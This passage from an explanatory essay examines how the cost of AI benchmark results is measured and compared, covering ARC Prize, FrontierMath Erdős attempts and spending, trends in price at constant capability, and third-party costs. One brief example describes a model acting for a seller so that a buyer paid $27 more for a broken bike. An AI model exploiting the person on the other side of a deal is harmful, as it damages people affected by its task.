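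The cost of a human player depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. It also estimated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents a game at electricity prices, about 19,000 times less than the $12.78. ARC Prize thinks energy is the closer comparison with AI, but the price of running Astra covers chips, buildings and staff as well as power. An engineer comparing brains with computers should use energy for both, while an employer choosing between a person and an AI has to count the wage.

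### Two problems or five

What counts as a success can depend on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

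Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, which brought its total to five. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI puts the cost of reaching five at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and stresses that the total of five is not a score.

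| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of all spending. Nearly all the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. A company that announced only the five solutions and what each successful attempt cost would make the solutions appear to cost about one-fiftieth of what they did. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power used. Adamczewski and Bloom take up his complaint and calculate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run, which they think may be modest for an important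 open problem.

Part of that money pays for translation into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. So a low score at $300 may mean that a model found the right idea but the money ran out before it could write the full proof in Lean.

A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on the seller's prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test began, so Epoch AI charged Astra's work at Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Astra disproved conjecture 1 during this run, apparently within the limit, but at the correct prices the disproof cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. If OpenAI halved its prices, an identical disproof would cost about $200 and would count, so Astra's score would rise from two to three without any change to the model. A limit on computing operations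 would avoid this, but a mathematician with a grant would learn less from the score about what she could afford.

Other people have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. This shows that AI can solve more than the 3% Astra solved, but a count of solved problems doesn't show how much anyone spent on them.

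### Whether the same ability is getting cheaper

Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a given ability is falling, largely because they price different things. Gundlach and colleagues priced a whole run of a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time (tokens are the pieces of words by which companies bill text). They then compared models with the same score, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

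From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on a set of graduate-level science questions and about 12 a year on competition mathematics. The overall estimate is a five- to tenfold fall each year. A software test gave a similar estimate, but from too little data to rule out no fall at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the two trends are compatible. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more. Some of the apparent progress therefore came with higher spending. When the researchers held cost fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast, though the effect was smaller for mathematics and software.

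Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, priced tokens instead. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ

Here β is how much more companies charge for a more capable model, and the monthly change in δₜ is the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of tokens rose by 0.07 a year, so buyers paid slightly more, but for better models. Adjusting for that improvement subtracts 0.58 a year. The net fall of 0.51 means that prices at constant capability dropped about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

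A 40% fall makes something about 1.7 times cheaper, far short of five or ten times. Part of the gap arises because Zhu averaged over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the best bargains. But even for the cheapest models above a given capability threshold, Zhu found that the price per token fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the threshold.

The number of tokens also matters. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The cost fell to roughly a third, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone who looked only at the price of tokens would have thought this ability was getting more expensive.

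| Source | What it prices | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, on the best-value models | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run on the best-scoring model | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
| Zhu | A token from a model of given capability, averaged over the market | About 1.7 times cheaper |
| Zhu | A completed task | Too uncertain to tell a rise from a fall |

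Zhu withdrew an earlier result on completed tasks. His only token counts came from the summer of 2026, and he had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. So his findings don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, or a newer estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman found that a given level of performance on five benchmarks had become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023.

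Zhu also found that a scale can be good enough to rank models but not to estimate how fast prices are falling. Six of the benchmarks his scale depends on showed signs that some models had trained on the answers. Leaving them out hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but with one way of handling measurement error, it cut the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. To work out how much cheaper an ability has become, researchers need to know how much better one model is than another, as well as which is better.

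Employers may care more about how the price compares with wages. A post published by Redwood Research estimates that, on the longest tasks that leading models can complete half the time, a successful run costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. If half of all runs fail and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about 6%, plus the cost of finding out which runs failed.

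### What an extra success is worth

Suppose one system succeeds at 88% of tasks and costs $20 for each, while another succeeds at 76% and costs 50 cents. The first has more ability at the price it charges. It gives the buyer 12 more successes in every hundred tasks and costs $19.50 more per task, so it is the better purchase only if a success is worth more than:

$19.50 / 0.12 = $162.50

A shop that gains $10 from each correctly written product description would make an average of $7.10 a task with the cheap system and lose $11.20 with the expensive one. A law firm that gains $1,000 from each correctly checked contract would make $759.50 with the cheap system and $860 with the expensive one. The shop and the law firm would therefore rank the two systems in opposite orders, even if they agreed on every score and price.

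The calculation assumes that the buyer gets one attempt and that a failure costs nothing beyond the fee. If the buyer can recognize a failure for free, she can run the cheap system again. If errors are independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 94% of the time, at an average cost of 62 cents, which beats the expensive system for every buyer. But errors often aren't independent, since a system may fail at the same kind of task every time. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one of Erdős's conjectures and failed every attempt at most of the others. Some buyers also can't recognize a failure. A shopkeeper who can't read French, for example, can't tell which French product descriptions need to be redone.

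### Whether a curve avoids naming the buyer

An examiner could publish the success rate at every budget, without choosing a budget or putting a value on success, and let buyers decide. This would remove much of the dispute, because when one system does better than another at every budget, nobody needs to know how much a success is worth. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that models anyone can download dominated the low and middle part of the cost range on science questions, while the lowest error rates mostly came from proprietary models. Where two systems' curves cross, as they do for the systems at 50 cents and $20, a reader needs a budget or a value for success to choose between them.

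Drawing the curve still requires decisions about cost. Zhu used list prices, which leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, so a bank and a student may face different curves for the same model. Time also matters. One of Astra's successful disproofs took 84 hours, which is acceptable to a mathematician who has waited years but too long for someone with a deadline tomorrow. The examiner also has to decide whether to allow repeated attempts, which depends on whether users can tell a success from a failure. A computer can check a Lean proof, but patients often can't tell whether medical advice is right.

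An examiner can report a curve without saying whose interests count, but she may have to say something about who is paying and what that person can check. These are facts about users, like the training of the novices in the biology trials, and she can report them without taking the user's side.

### Adding the costs to other people

Costs to third parties can change which system is the better choice. Suppose a buyer gains $60 from each success and a bystander loses $200 from each failure. The buyer makes $45.10 per task with the cheap system and $32.80 with the expensive one, so the buyer prefers the cheap one. But the cheap system fails twice as often. When the bystander's losses are included, it produces a net loss of $2.90 per task, while the expensive system produces a net gain of $8.80.

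To add the costs this way, somebody has to put a price on the bystander's loss and count a dollar to her the same as a dollar to the buyer. Economists do this routinely, but a bystander who never agreed to the risk may reject the calculation, especially if nobody is going to compensate her. The examiner could instead report her losses separately, at $48 a task for the cheap system and $24 for the expensive one. Then nobody has to decide how to weigh her dollars against the buyer's, but neither system comes out better overall, because the cheap one is better for the buyer and the expensive one is better for the bystander.

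Separate reporting works best for costs that arise whenever the system runs, such as the electricity it uses. An examiner can measure kilowatt-hours per task without deciding how bad they are. Most other costs depend on what people do with the system. The colleague in Anthropic's market paid $27 more for the broken bike because a better model acted for the seller. The same model might have saved her money if it had acted for her, so there is no single cost per task to plot on the model's curve.

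Other effects come from everyone's purchases combined. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best models keep getting more expensive to run, access may narrow to people and organizations with large budgets. They also note that running a single benchmark can now cost thousands of dollars, more than many academic groups can afford, so private companies do more of the testing and publish only some of their results.
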